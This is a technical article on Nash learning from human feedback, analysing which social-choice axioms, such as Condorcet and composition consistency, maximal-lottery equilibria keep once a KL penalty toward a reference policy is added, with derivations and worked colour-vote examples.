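# Which social-choice axioms survive KL regularization of Nash preference games

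## Preference games, maximal lotteries and the KL penalty

Late in the training of a language model, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which one they prefer. They usually use the answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Nash learning from human feedback instead uses the comparisons directly as payoffs in a game between two language models, and training aims at the game's equilibrium.

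People disagree about which responses are better, so both methods have to combine conflicting preferences, and in that respect both are voting rules. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, judges them by axioms. For instance, a rule should pick an option that beats all the others, and entering the same option twice should not change the result. Nash learning without a penalty does very well on these axioms. But developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the equilibrium. How well the method still satisfies the axioms depends on the strength of the penalty and on the starting model.

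### A vote without a winner

Suppose the prompt asks for a favourite colour and the possible responses are red, blue and green. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue, and Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

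Write P(y,z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z, with P(y,y) set at one half. The margin M(y,z) = P(y,z) − P(z,y) runs from −1, when everybody prefers z, to 1, when everybody prefers y. For the three voters, with P first in each cell and M after it:

| | against red | against blue | against green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3 |
| blue | 1/3, −1/3 | 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 |
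| green | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3 | 1/2, 0 |

Every row has a negative margin. If the model always answers red, two out of three people would prefer green. If it always answers green, two out of three would prefer blue, and if it always answers blue, two out of three would prefer red. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each other response, even though each voter's own ranking is transitive. A reward model cannot represent this pattern, because red would need a higher score than blue, blue than green, and green than red. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove more generally that, leaving ties aside, a reward model that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

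How often this happens is less clear. Liu and colleagues show that if at least three annotators draw their rankings independently at random, without favoring particular responses too strongly, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero. Real preferences are not random draws, though. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) cite strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters, using a spatial model of preferences common in political science, where the chance of a Condorcet winner drops from 98% with three candidates to 59% with fifty. A language model can answer most prompts in far more than fifty ways, so it seems safest to plan both for prompts that have a Condorcet winner and for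 prompts that don't.

### The preference game and the maximal lottery

A policy is a probability distribution over the responses to a given prompt. A language model is one policy per prompt, and a single prompt is enough for everything that follows. Let one player choose a policy π and the other a policy π′. Each policy produces a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers the first response:

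P(π,π′) = Σ π(y) π′(z) P(y,z), summed over all pairs of responses.

The second player gets the rest, 1 − P(π,π′). Both players face the same options, so neither can guarantee more than one half, and at equilibrium each gets exactly that. An equilibrium policy is one that no opponent beats on average. In terms of margins, π must satisfy

Σ π(y) M(y,z) ≥ 0 for every response z.

Checking single responses is enough, because the margin against a mixed opponent is an average of the margins against the responses in the mixture. Social choice theorists call a policy with this property a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and Brandl and colleagues note that there is only one when the number of voters is odd.

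For the colour cycle the calculation takes three lines. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of red, blue and green.

- Against red, the expected margin is (g − b)/3, so g must be at least b.
- Against blue it is (r − g)/3, so r must be at least g.
- Against green it is (b − r)/3, so b must be at least r.

All three can hold only if r = b = g, and the maximal lottery gives each colour one third.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the same calculation gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the *other two*. A response does well by beating a popular response, even by a small margin. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three types of people, in shares 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2. The resulting margins form a cycle and have the same three values. The equilibrium gives two responses probability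 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third 1/3 − ε. As ε passes through zero, these probabilities change only slightly, whereas a policy that maximizes a fitted reward jumps from always giving one response to always giving another.

Another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues has five people. Two rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is a Condorcet winner with a margin of 1/5 over each. The policy "always blue" has expected margins of 1/5, 1/5 and 0 against red, green and blue. It is a maximal lottery because none of these is negative. It is the only one, because any policy that gives blue a probability b below one has an expected margin of −(1 − b)/5 against blue.

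RLHF gets this profile wrong, at least in its idealized form. With unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each response, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is their average win rate against responses drawn from a given distribution. With the other two colours weighted equally, red wins 70% of its comparisons on average, blue 60% and green 20%. Red comes first because it does so well against green, which nobody ranks first.

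Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, aims at the equilibrium of the preference game, a policy that no other policy beats. Developers first train a preference model, a network that estimates P for any two responses, and then train the language model toward that equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the KL penalty, the target is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. They also ran experiments on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 synthetic comparisons per population. On the majority profile above, standard RLHF produced red almost always, and a self-play method from the Nash learning family produced blue almost always. On the cycle, RLHF produced green with probability one, purely because of randomness in training, while the self-play model produced each colour about a third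 of the time. The theory predicts both results, though the experiments used three colour words, which are much simpler than real prompts.

### The axioms

*Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to give the Condorcet winner probability one whenever one exists, as the maximal lottery did with blue. The unpenalized game satisfies this for a wide range of payoffs. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the payoff P with an arbitrary function of P and shows that, leaving ties aside, the Condorcet winner still gets probability one as long as the payoff for a loss is lower than for a tie and the payoff for a win is at least as high as for a tie. A preference model can therefore get the percentages badly wrong without breaking Condorcet consistency, provided it puts every majority on the correct side of one half.

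*Smith consistency* extends the idea to profiles without a winner. It requires all the probability to go to the Smith set, the smallest nonempty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If we add brown to the three-voter cycle at the bottom of everyone's ranking, the Smith set is red, blue and green, and brown must get no probability. Brown is also a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to every other response by majority. A weaker axiom rules out only Condorcet losers.

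*Population consistency* says that if two groups of voters would choose the same lottery, their union may choose it too. Ana, Bob and Carla's maximal lottery gives each alternative probability one third. A second trio with exactly the opposite rankings produces the reverse cycle and the same lottery. In the group of six every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including this one. The axiom holds in general because the margins of the merged group are a weighted average of the margins of its parts, so a lottery whose expected margin against every alternative is nonnegative in both parts also has nonnegative expected margins in the union. The axiom says "may" because maximal lotteries fail a stronger version, which would forbid the union from choosing anything the two groups did not both choose, in tied cases like this one.

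The next two axioms deal with duplicates. A *component* is a set of responses that every voter ranks next to one another, so each voter ranks all of them the same way relative to any response outside the set. The members of a component are *clones*. In a language model, clones can be different strings with the same content, such as "Blue" and "My favourite is blue". *Cloning consistency* requires that adding clones of a response leave the probabilities of all responses outside the component unchanged. For example, adding "My favourite is blue" to the colour cycle must leave red and green at one third each.

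*Composition consistency* also requires the rule to divide the component's probability among its members as it would if they were the only options. Suppose two of the three voters prefer the short phrasing. The maximal lottery over just the two phrasings gives the short one probability one, so in the full vote the short phrasing must get all of blue's third and the long one nothing. A rule that splits two options in proportion to their votes would have to give the short phrasing 2/9 and the long one 1/9.

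*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* has more than one definition. Kenneth Arrow's version, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues use for rules with a single winner, requires the choice between two responses to depend only on how people rank those two. Brandl and colleagues use *agenda consistency*, which has two requirements. A lottery chosen from a large menu must still be chosen after responses with zero probability are deleted, and a lottery chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two combined. In the five-person profile, the maximal lottery still picks blue with certainty after green is deleted, as agenda consistency requires, whereas the Borda winner switches from red to blue. In the cycle, deleting green raises the probability of red, which beats blue by two to one, from a third to certainty. This violates a strict reading of Arrow's version, because nobody's ranking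 of red and blue changed, but it does not violate agenda consistency, because green had positive probability.

*Ex post efficiency* requires that a response get probability zero if there is another response that everyone prefers to it. All five people in the majority profile prefer red to green, so green must get probability zero. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition for reward models, *unanimity*, which requires only that the response everyone prefers get the higher score.

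A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can get a better lottery by misreporting. Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. If Ana, whose true order is red, blue, green, moves blue to the top, blue beats both rivals and wins outright. She gains if she likes blue nearly as much as red and dislikes green. According to Brandl and colleagues, the only ex post efficient, strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. Maximal lotteries do resist manipulation whenever the true preferences have a strict Condorcet winner.

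### The characterization theorem

Many rules satisfy some of these axioms. What sets maximal lotteries apart is a theorem of Brandl, Brandt and Seedig: within a standard class of rules, maximal lotteries are the only one that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. The original proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carry the result over to electorates with a finite number of voters. A rule in their class takes any such electorate, and any finite menu of options from an infinite stock, and returns a nonempty set of lotteries. If it returns two lotteries it also returns every mixture of them. It must meet four further conditions:

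- Homogeneity: replicating the whole electorate changes nothing.
- Faithfulness: with one voter and two options, the rule does not return only the option that the voter likes less.
- Continuity: if a lottery is the sole choice whenever a fixed group joins any number of copies of an electorate, the electorate on its own may choose that lottery too.
- Resolvability: whenever the rule returns several lotteries, adding one suitable voter brings it down to a single lottery.

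These conditions are weak, and the characterization depends mostly on the two consistency axioms. Neither axiom alone is enough to single out maximal lotteries. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but fails composition consistency. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a rule that keeps composition consistency but loses population consistency, because cubed margins no longer average when groups merge. A seemingly technical change to the payoffs can therefore make a rule violate one of its defining axioms.

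Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule that returns plain sets of winners, without meaningful probabilities, can combine population consistency even with cloning consistency. Randomization makes the combination possible. The theorem requires the infinite stock of options, but a language model with a cap on response length has only finitely many responses. For finite stocks, Brandl and Brandt describe other rules that satisfy both axioms, though they add that these rules still select approximately maximal lotteries.

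### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), with the natural logarithm.

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under μ. If μ gives blue and red probability 0.5 each and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric, since swapping π and μ in the example gives about 0.51. It is infinite if a response has positive probability under π but zero probability under μ, so the analysis assumes that μ gives every candidate response positive probability.

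Munos and colleagues build this quantity into the preference game. Fix a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training, and a strength τ > 0. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π,π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ).

Each player is penalized for its own departure from μ. The opponent's penalty appears with a plus sign because the two payoffs must still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas ties can give the unpenalized game several maximal lotteries. Some authors use M = 2P − 1 as the payoff instead of P, in which case a penalty weight of 2τ gives the same equilibrium.

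Suppose 60% of people prefer blue to red, the reference policy μ gives each color probability 0.5, and τ = 0.1. Raising the probability of blue from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the win rate by 0.04, whatever the opponent does, and the KL penalty by 0.037, so the player gains slightly. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the win rate by 0.05 but the penalty by 0.069, so the player would do better to stay at 0.5. A player in the penalized game therefore stops short of certainty even though the majority prefers blue.

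Developers accept this for practical reasons. The preference model is an estimate, and Munos and colleagues note that it may be more accurate for responses the reference policy would produce, for example because that policy generated the training data. They also mention cases where the result has to stay close to a policy already known to be safe. Developers also want to keep the model fluent. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in RLHF the reference policy carries the model's command of language and its knowledge of what a reasonable response looks like, and that without a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty steadies learning when the reward model is noisy.

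The KL penalty is not compulsory. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without an explicit KL term, and argues that the penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not repair the reward. The same argument applies to Nash learning, where the penalty limits the damage from a faulty preference model without repairing the model.

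Most of the social-choice results above concern the game without the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues let the penalty's weight go to zero, reasoning that it is small in practice. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* criticizes this habit, since essentially all practical algorithms use some such penalty, and reports that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the maximal lottery, which it calls the von Neumann winner. But the improvement cannot extend to every axiom. For a fixed reference policy, the penalized equilibrium meets all four of Brandl and Brandt's background conditions but is not the maximal lottery, so it must violate population consistency, composition consistency or both.

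## How the penalty moves the equilibrium

One equation determines the equilibrium π of the penalized game from the votes, the reference policy μ and the penalty strength τ. Most of the penalty's effects on the voting axioms follow from that equation.

### The fixed-point equation

Fix the opponent's policy π′ and look for the best reply. The opponent's own penalty is now a constant, so the first player only has to maximize

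Σ π(y) P(y,π′) − τ KL(π‖μ),

where P(y,π′) is the share of comparisons that response y wins against responses from π′. Consider the policy

b(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y,π′)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives P(y,π′) = τ log(b(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Put this into the player's objective and the terms in μ cancel, leaving

τ log Z − τ KL(π‖b).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = b, where the divergence is zero. So b is the only best reply.

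Now write (Mπ)(y) = Σ M(y,z) π(z), summed over z, for the expected margin of response y against the policy π. Since P(y,π′) equals one half plus half of (Mπ′)(y), and the one half is the same for every response, it disappears into the constant. At an equilibrium where both players use π, the policy must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) = μ(y) exp((Mπ)(y)/2τ) / Z.

This is a fixed-point equation because the unknown policy π appears on both sides. Each response's equilibrium probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's margin against the equilibrium policy. The factor is never zero, so every response keeps some probability, however badly it does in the vote.

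Munos and colleagues get existence from a minimax theorem for payoffs that are concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's. Uniqueness has a short proof. Suppose π and π′ are best replies to each other. Taking logarithms of the two best-reply equations and subtracting gives

log π(y) − log π′(y) = (M(π′ − π))(y)/2τ + a constant.

Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and summing over responses turns the left side into KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π). On the right, the constant drops out because both policies sum to one, and the remaining terms cancel in pairs because M(y,z) = −M(z,y). Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the two players use the same policy. The same steps show that any two policies that solve the fixed-point equation are equal.

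McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) studied equilibria of this kind in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to model games between people who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect the other players to do the same. In the logit version, a strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected payoff. The constant is larger when players make fewer errors. If μ is uniform, the fixed-point equation is the logit version with 1/τ as the constant. The randomness in McKelvey and Palfrey's model comes from players' errors, whereas the developer of a language model sets it by choosing τ.

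A uniform μ would be useless for language, because nearly all strings are gibberish. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum...* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) covers the general case, in which the penalty pulls the players toward any chosen policy, called a magnet. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies the name quantal response equilibrium to penalized Nash learning and lists four training algorithms that are designed to reach this fixed point. The results below are about the fixed point, so they hold for any of those algorithms to the extent that it converges.

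### The lift identity

The lift of a response is its probability under π divided by its probability under μ. By the fixed-point equation,

log lift(y) = (Mπ)(y)/2τ − log Z.

To find log Z, average both sides over responses from π. The average of the left side is KL(π‖μ), by definition. The average margin of π against itself is zero, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. So −log Z = KL(π‖μ), and

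log lift(y) = KL(π‖μ) + (Mπ)(y)/2τ.

A response that ties with π gains probability relative to μ by a factor of exp(KL(π‖μ)). A response loses probability only if it loses to π by a margin of more than 2τ KL(π‖μ).

Averaging the identity over μ instead of π gives something a developer can check. The left side becomes −KL(μ‖π), and rearranging shows that the expected margin of π over the reference policy is

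2τ [KL(π‖μ) + KL(μ‖π)].

So the equilibrium beats the reference policy unless the two are identical. Because no margin can exceed 1, the two divergences add up to at most 1/2τ, and the identity implies that no response's log lift exceeds 1/τ.

In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried four values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02 and settled on 0.008. With a larger language model as judge, their best Nash-trained model beat the starting model in 98% of comparisons. An exact equilibrium with that win rate under its own preference model would have a margin of 0.96 over μ, so its two divergences would add up to 0.96/0.016, or 60 nats per prompt. (One nat is a factor of 2.72 in probability.) The ceiling at this τ is 62.5 nats, so by this measure penalties of the size they used are weak.

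### Two responses

With only two responses the equation has an exact solution. Let blue beat red by a margin m. Blue's expected margin against π is m·π(red), and red's is −m·π(blue). The difference between them is m, whatever π is, because the two probabilities add up to one. Hence

log(π(blue)/π(red)) = log(μ(blue)/μ(red)) + m/2τ.

The penalty shifts the equilibrium log-odds by m/(2τ) from those of the reference policy. For a 60–40 majority in favour of blue, m is 0.2, so at τ = 0.1 the shift is 1 and the odds of blue rise by a factor of 2.72. If the reference policy gives each colour one half, blue ends up at 73%. If it gives blue 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 2.72:99, and blue reaches only 2.7%, even though a clear majority prefers it. Raising blue from 1% to one half would take a shift of log 99, about 4.6, which requires a τ of about 0.022.

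| τ | odds of the 60–40 favourite rise by a factor of | favourite starting at 1% | favourite starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.008 | 268,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.008, the equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the majority's favourite by 268,000. This makes the favourite almost certain to be chosen if its reference probability is 1%, but raises its probability to only 21% if it starts at one in a million.

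The shift can never exceed 1/(2τ), because a margin cannot exceed 1. At τ = 0.1, even a response that everybody prefers gains only 5 nats of log-odds, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 60%. RLHF with the usual Bradley–Terry reward model has no such limit, because the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of the majority, which grow without bound as the majority approaches unanimity.

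With more responses, the starting probabilities get smaller and the problem gets worse. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, studies a case that applies directly here. One option is best, the others are all equally worse, and the penalty pulls toward a uniform distribution. The best option gains little until the penalty weight falls to about the payoff gap divided by the logarithm of the number of options. Suppose one response beats each of a million others by 60–40, and the others tie among themselves. The two-response formula still holds if we count all the others as a single rival. The payoff gap is 0.1 and the logarithm is 13.8, so τ has to fall to about 0.007 before the best response reaches probability one half. Whether a Condorcet winner wins under the penalty therefore depends on μ as well as on the votes.

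### Three colours and a lopsided reference policy

In a cycle the opponent's policy matters, and there is no such simple formula. Take the vote of Ana, Bob and Carla again, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by a margin of 1/3. Suppose the reference policy answers red 80% of the time and blue and green 10% each. Solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives:

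| τ | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.089 | 0.113 |
| 0.2 | 0.751 | 0.065 | 0.184 |
| 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.132 | 0.419 |
| 0.008 | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.365 |
| no penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At τ = 0.05 the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.45 for red, 0.13 for blue and 0.42 for green, although the three colours have symmetric support. The penalty keeps red above one third. Green is nearly as likely, because it beats red and the penalty keeps red common. Blue starts with the same probability as green but mostly meets red, which beats it. As the penalty weakens, blue's probability falls at first and recovers only once green is common enough for blue to benefit from beating it.

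The lift identity makes these numbers easy to check. Against the equilibrium at τ = 0.05, red has an expected margin of −0.096, blue −0.010 and green 0.105. Dividing each margin by 2τ = 0.1 and adding KL(π‖μ) = 0.378 gives log lifts of −0.58, 0.28 and 1.43, or lifts of 0.56, 1.32 and 4.19. Multiplying these lifts by the reference probabilities reproduces the row in the table.

### As the penalty vanishes

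A very weak penalty gives an equilibrium close to a maximal lottery. When there are several maximal lotteries, the penalty also determines which one the equilibrium is close to.

Let p be any maximal lottery and average the lift identity over responses from p. The average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) under p equals KL(p‖μ) − KL(p‖π), so

KL(p‖μ) = KL(π‖μ) + KL(p‖π) + (expected margin of p over π)/2τ.

Every term on the right is at least zero, the last one because a maximal lottery never loses on average, so KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(p‖μ). At every penalty strength, the equilibrium is at least as close to the reference policy as any maximal lottery. In the colour cycle, the maximal lottery is 0.511 nats from μ and the equilibrium at τ = 0.05 is 0.378 nats away. The difference of 0.133 nats is KL(p‖π), because p ties with every policy and the last term is therefore zero.

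Next, let τ go to zero. Rearranged, the lift identity reads

(Mπ)(y) = 2τ [log lift(y) − KL(π‖μ)].

A response's lift cannot exceed 1/μ(y), because its probability under π is at most one. So the right side is at most 2τ log(1/μ(y)), which goes to zero for every response. In the limit no response beats π, which makes the limit a maximal lottery. By the previous result, it is also no further from μ than any other maximal lottery. Only one policy fits both descriptions, because mixtures of maximal lotteries are again maximal lotteries, and a mixture of two that were equally close to μ would be closer than either. *So the vanishing penalty selects the maximal lottery with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy.*

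When the votes allow more than one maximal lottery, the reference policy μ determines which one the equilibrium approaches as the penalty shrinks to zero. Suppose that red and blue tie, both beat green, and μ gives the three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Every mixture of red and blue is then a maximal lottery. The limit keeps μ's three-to-one ratio of red to blue, so red gets 75% and blue gets 25%. The split is the same even if everyone prefers red to green and blue beats green only narrowly. In the group of six voters whose margins are all zero, the equilibrium equals μ at every τ.

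Exact ties will be rare when a preference model supplies the margins, but near-ties behave much the same. With two responses, any margin below 2τ shifts the log-odds by less than one nat. For example, at τ = 0.008, a 50.5–49.5 majority multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

Algorithms without a fixed reference policy may pick a different equilibrium. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several standard solvers from uniform policies on small zero-sum games with many equilibria, including 180 randomly generated ones. Regularized Nash Dynamics, which penalizes departures from a reference policy that it updates during the run, reached the equilibrium closest to uniform in all the random games and came very near it in a simplified form of poker. CFR+, a popular solver that averages over its past strategies, reached a less uniform equilibrium in 94% of the 162 random games on which both converged.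 So two developers could run sound algorithms on the same votes and end up with different maximal lotteries. The argument above proves the rule for a fixed μ, an exactly solved preference game and τ going to zero, but Leal only conjectures it for solvers whose reference policy moves.

How fast the equilibrium converges depends on the votes. Weed shows that in linear programs the error shrinks exponentially once the penalty is weak enough. The two-response game behaves the same way, since the loser's odds are proportional to exp(−m/2τ). Convergence is slower in cycles. In the colour cycle, all three log lifts approach fixed values, so the margins against π, which are 2τ times the bracket above, shrink only in proportion to τ. At τ = 0.008 green is still three percentage points above one third, and halving τ would roughly halve that excess.

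Lowering τ to get closer to the maximal lottery also makes the equilibrium harder to reach in training. Sokota and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the penalized equilibrium exponentially fast, but only with a step size that shrinks in proportion to the penalty. In Leal's experiments, the same algorithm, run with a weak penalty and a fixed reference policy, cycled on several games without converging. Munos and colleagues prove that after T exact updates their algorithm, Nash-MD, is within 8/(τ²(T+1)) nats of the equilibrium. For τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the length of their training runs, this guarantees only that the divergence is at most 12.5 nats, which is a weak bound, though the runs may have done far better.

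### How badly the equilibrium can lose

Nothing beats a maximal lottery on average. Some responses do beat the penalized equilibrium, and the rearranged identity limits by how much:

(Mπ)(y) ≤ 2τ log(1/μ(y)).

In the colour cycle at τ = 0.05, green beats the equilibrium by 0.105. This is less than half the bound for a response with reference probability 0.1, which is 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23.

This guarantee is useful for a short list of answers but worthless for a long text. Each further word multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so a response of a few hundred words can easily have a log-probability of −300 under the reference policy. At τ = 0.008 the bound is then 2 × 0.008 × 300 = 4.8, which rules out nothing because no margin can exceed 1. The bound becomes uninformative once log(1/μ(y)) reaches 1/(2τ), which is 62.5 nats here, or about 63 tokens at an average of one nat per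 token. To guarantee that a 300-nat text beats the equilibrium by no more than 0.1, τ would have to be about 0.00017, roughly one-fiftieth of the value Munos and colleagues chose.

The ceiling on lift leads to a similar conclusion. At τ = 0.008, no response's log-probability can rise by more than 125 nats, so a response that starts at −300 can't end above −175. The equilibrium will practically never produce a long answer like that word for word, however strongly people prefer it.

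The equilibrium can still favour a *kind* of answer. In the penalized game no policy π′ gets more than one half against π, and writing this out in terms of margins gives

expected margin of π′ over π ≤ 2τ [KL(π′‖μ) − KL(π‖μ)].

Let π′ be the reference policy μ restricted to some set of responses, such as all those that answer "blue" in whatever words. Its divergence from μ is log(1/p), where p is the set's total probability under μ. If μ answers "blue" 1% of the time, a model that always answered "blue", in μ's own phrasings, would beat the equilibrium at τ = 0.008 by a margin of at most 0.074, or 53.7% to 46.3%. The bound is therefore informative for long texts when applied to groups of texts that μ produces reasonably often.

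If π′ is no further from μ than π is, the right side of the same inequality is zero or negative, so π′ cannot beat π. The equilibrium is therefore a kind of maximal lottery within a budget, because no policy at least as close to the reference policy beats it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, impose a budget directly by requiring both players to stay within a fixed KL divergence of μ, and show that this is equivalent to the penalty.

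They then compare the average utility each method achieves with that of the best policy within the budget. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and picks the better of two responses more reliably as a parameter β grows. Nash learning falls short of the best average utility by a factor of at most about β/2 when β is large, whatever the reference policy and the budget. They prove that no method can guarantee better when each person supplies only one comparison. For RLHF with a budget, the worst-case factor grows exponentially in β. So the penalty restricts which policies Nash learning can reach, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee on average utility relative to the best of those policies.

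### A very strong penalty

When τ is large, π stays close to μ. All log lifts are then at most of order 1/τ, so replacing (Mπ)(y) by (Mμ)(y) in the lift identity changes the right side only by something of order 1/τ². The term KL(π‖μ) is of that order too: by the formula for the margin of π over μ, it is at most that margin divided by 2τ, and the margin itself shrinks like 1/τ as the two policies merge. What remains is

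log lift(y) ≈ (Mμ)(y)/2τ.

(Mμ)(y) is the average margin of y against responses from the reference policy μ. It equals twice y's Borda score against μ, minus one, so under a strong penalty the responses with the highest Borda scores gain the most. In the colour cycle with the lopsided μ, the average margins are 0 for red, −0.233 for blue and 0.233 for green. At τ = 1 the formula gives a fall to 0.089 for blue and a rise to 0.112 for green, and the exact values are 0.089 and 0.113.

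Halpern and colleagues show that RLHF with an idealized Bradley–Terry reward model and a KL penalty gives higher lift to responses with higher Borda scores, measured against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If the reference policy supplied them, RLHF and strongly penalized Nash learning produce the same ordering of responses by lift. If the preferences are also close to even, the amounts of lift match when the RLHF penalty is four times as large, because a small advantage in win rate corresponds to an advantage about four times as large in Bradley–Terry score. A developer who raises τ as a precaution therefore moves away from maximal lotteries and toward the Borda rule, which Nash learning was meant to replace.

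The lift identity also applies between the two limits, so at every τ, Nash learning orders lifts exactly by the Borda score against its own output, π. RLHF would give the same order if the comparisons came from π instead of μ. As τ falls, the responses used for comparison shift from the old model's to the new model's.

Even when a reward model fits the preferences perfectly, the two methods can agree on the order of lifts and still produce different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. Without any restriction, reward maximization and the preference game both choose B. If A must be exactly twice as likely as B, a restriction that a strong penalty on part of the policy can approximate, the highest average score comes from giving A two thirds and B one third. This mixture averages 0.73, against 0.69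 for always answering C. But C wins 50 out of 99 comparisons with the mixture, so the preference game selects C. B's high score makes up for A's low score in the average reward, but it helps less in the preference game because B's probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1.

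## Condorcet winners under the penalty

Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, the preference game without a penalty is Condorcet consistent, meaning that its only equilibrium gives a Condorcet winner probability one. As with blue in the five-person vote, this is because a policy that gives the winner c a probability b below one loses to "always c" by at least m(1 − b), where m is c's smallest margin over any rival. With only three responses, a winner usually exists. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of randomly drawn populations produced a cycle.

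Liu and colleagues show that, even without a Condorcet winner, the responses divide into ranked tiers in exactly one way if there are no ties. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a majority cycle. The top tier is the Smith set. Every unpenalized equilibrium assigns all its probability to responses in this set, but not necessarily to all of them. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them probability one third each and the fourth zero.

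Smith consistency is more sensitive to distorted payoffs than Condorcet consistency, which only requires a preference model to get the majorities right. Shi and colleagues give the exact condition for Smith consistency when payoffs are a function of P that is continuous at one half. The payoff for a loss must be lower than for a tie, and the payoffs for winning and losing the same comparison must average to the payoff for a tie. P itself meets this condition, and so does the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P). A preference model can fail it if its estimates for the two orders of a pair don't add up to 100%, for example if it estimates that 60% of people prefer red to blue and 45% prefer blue to red. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use don't rule this out. They leave the effect of regularization to future work.

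### Why the exact axiom fails

With a KL penalty, Condorcet consistency and Smith consistency both fail at every τ above zero, because every response keeps some probability and a Condorcet winner can therefore never reach probability one. The lift identity implies that every response keeps at least exp(−1/(2τ)) of its reference probability, because margins are at least −1 and divergences are at least zero. This lower bound is 0.7% of the reference probability at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues settled on, it is less than one part in 10²⁷, which is too small to notice.

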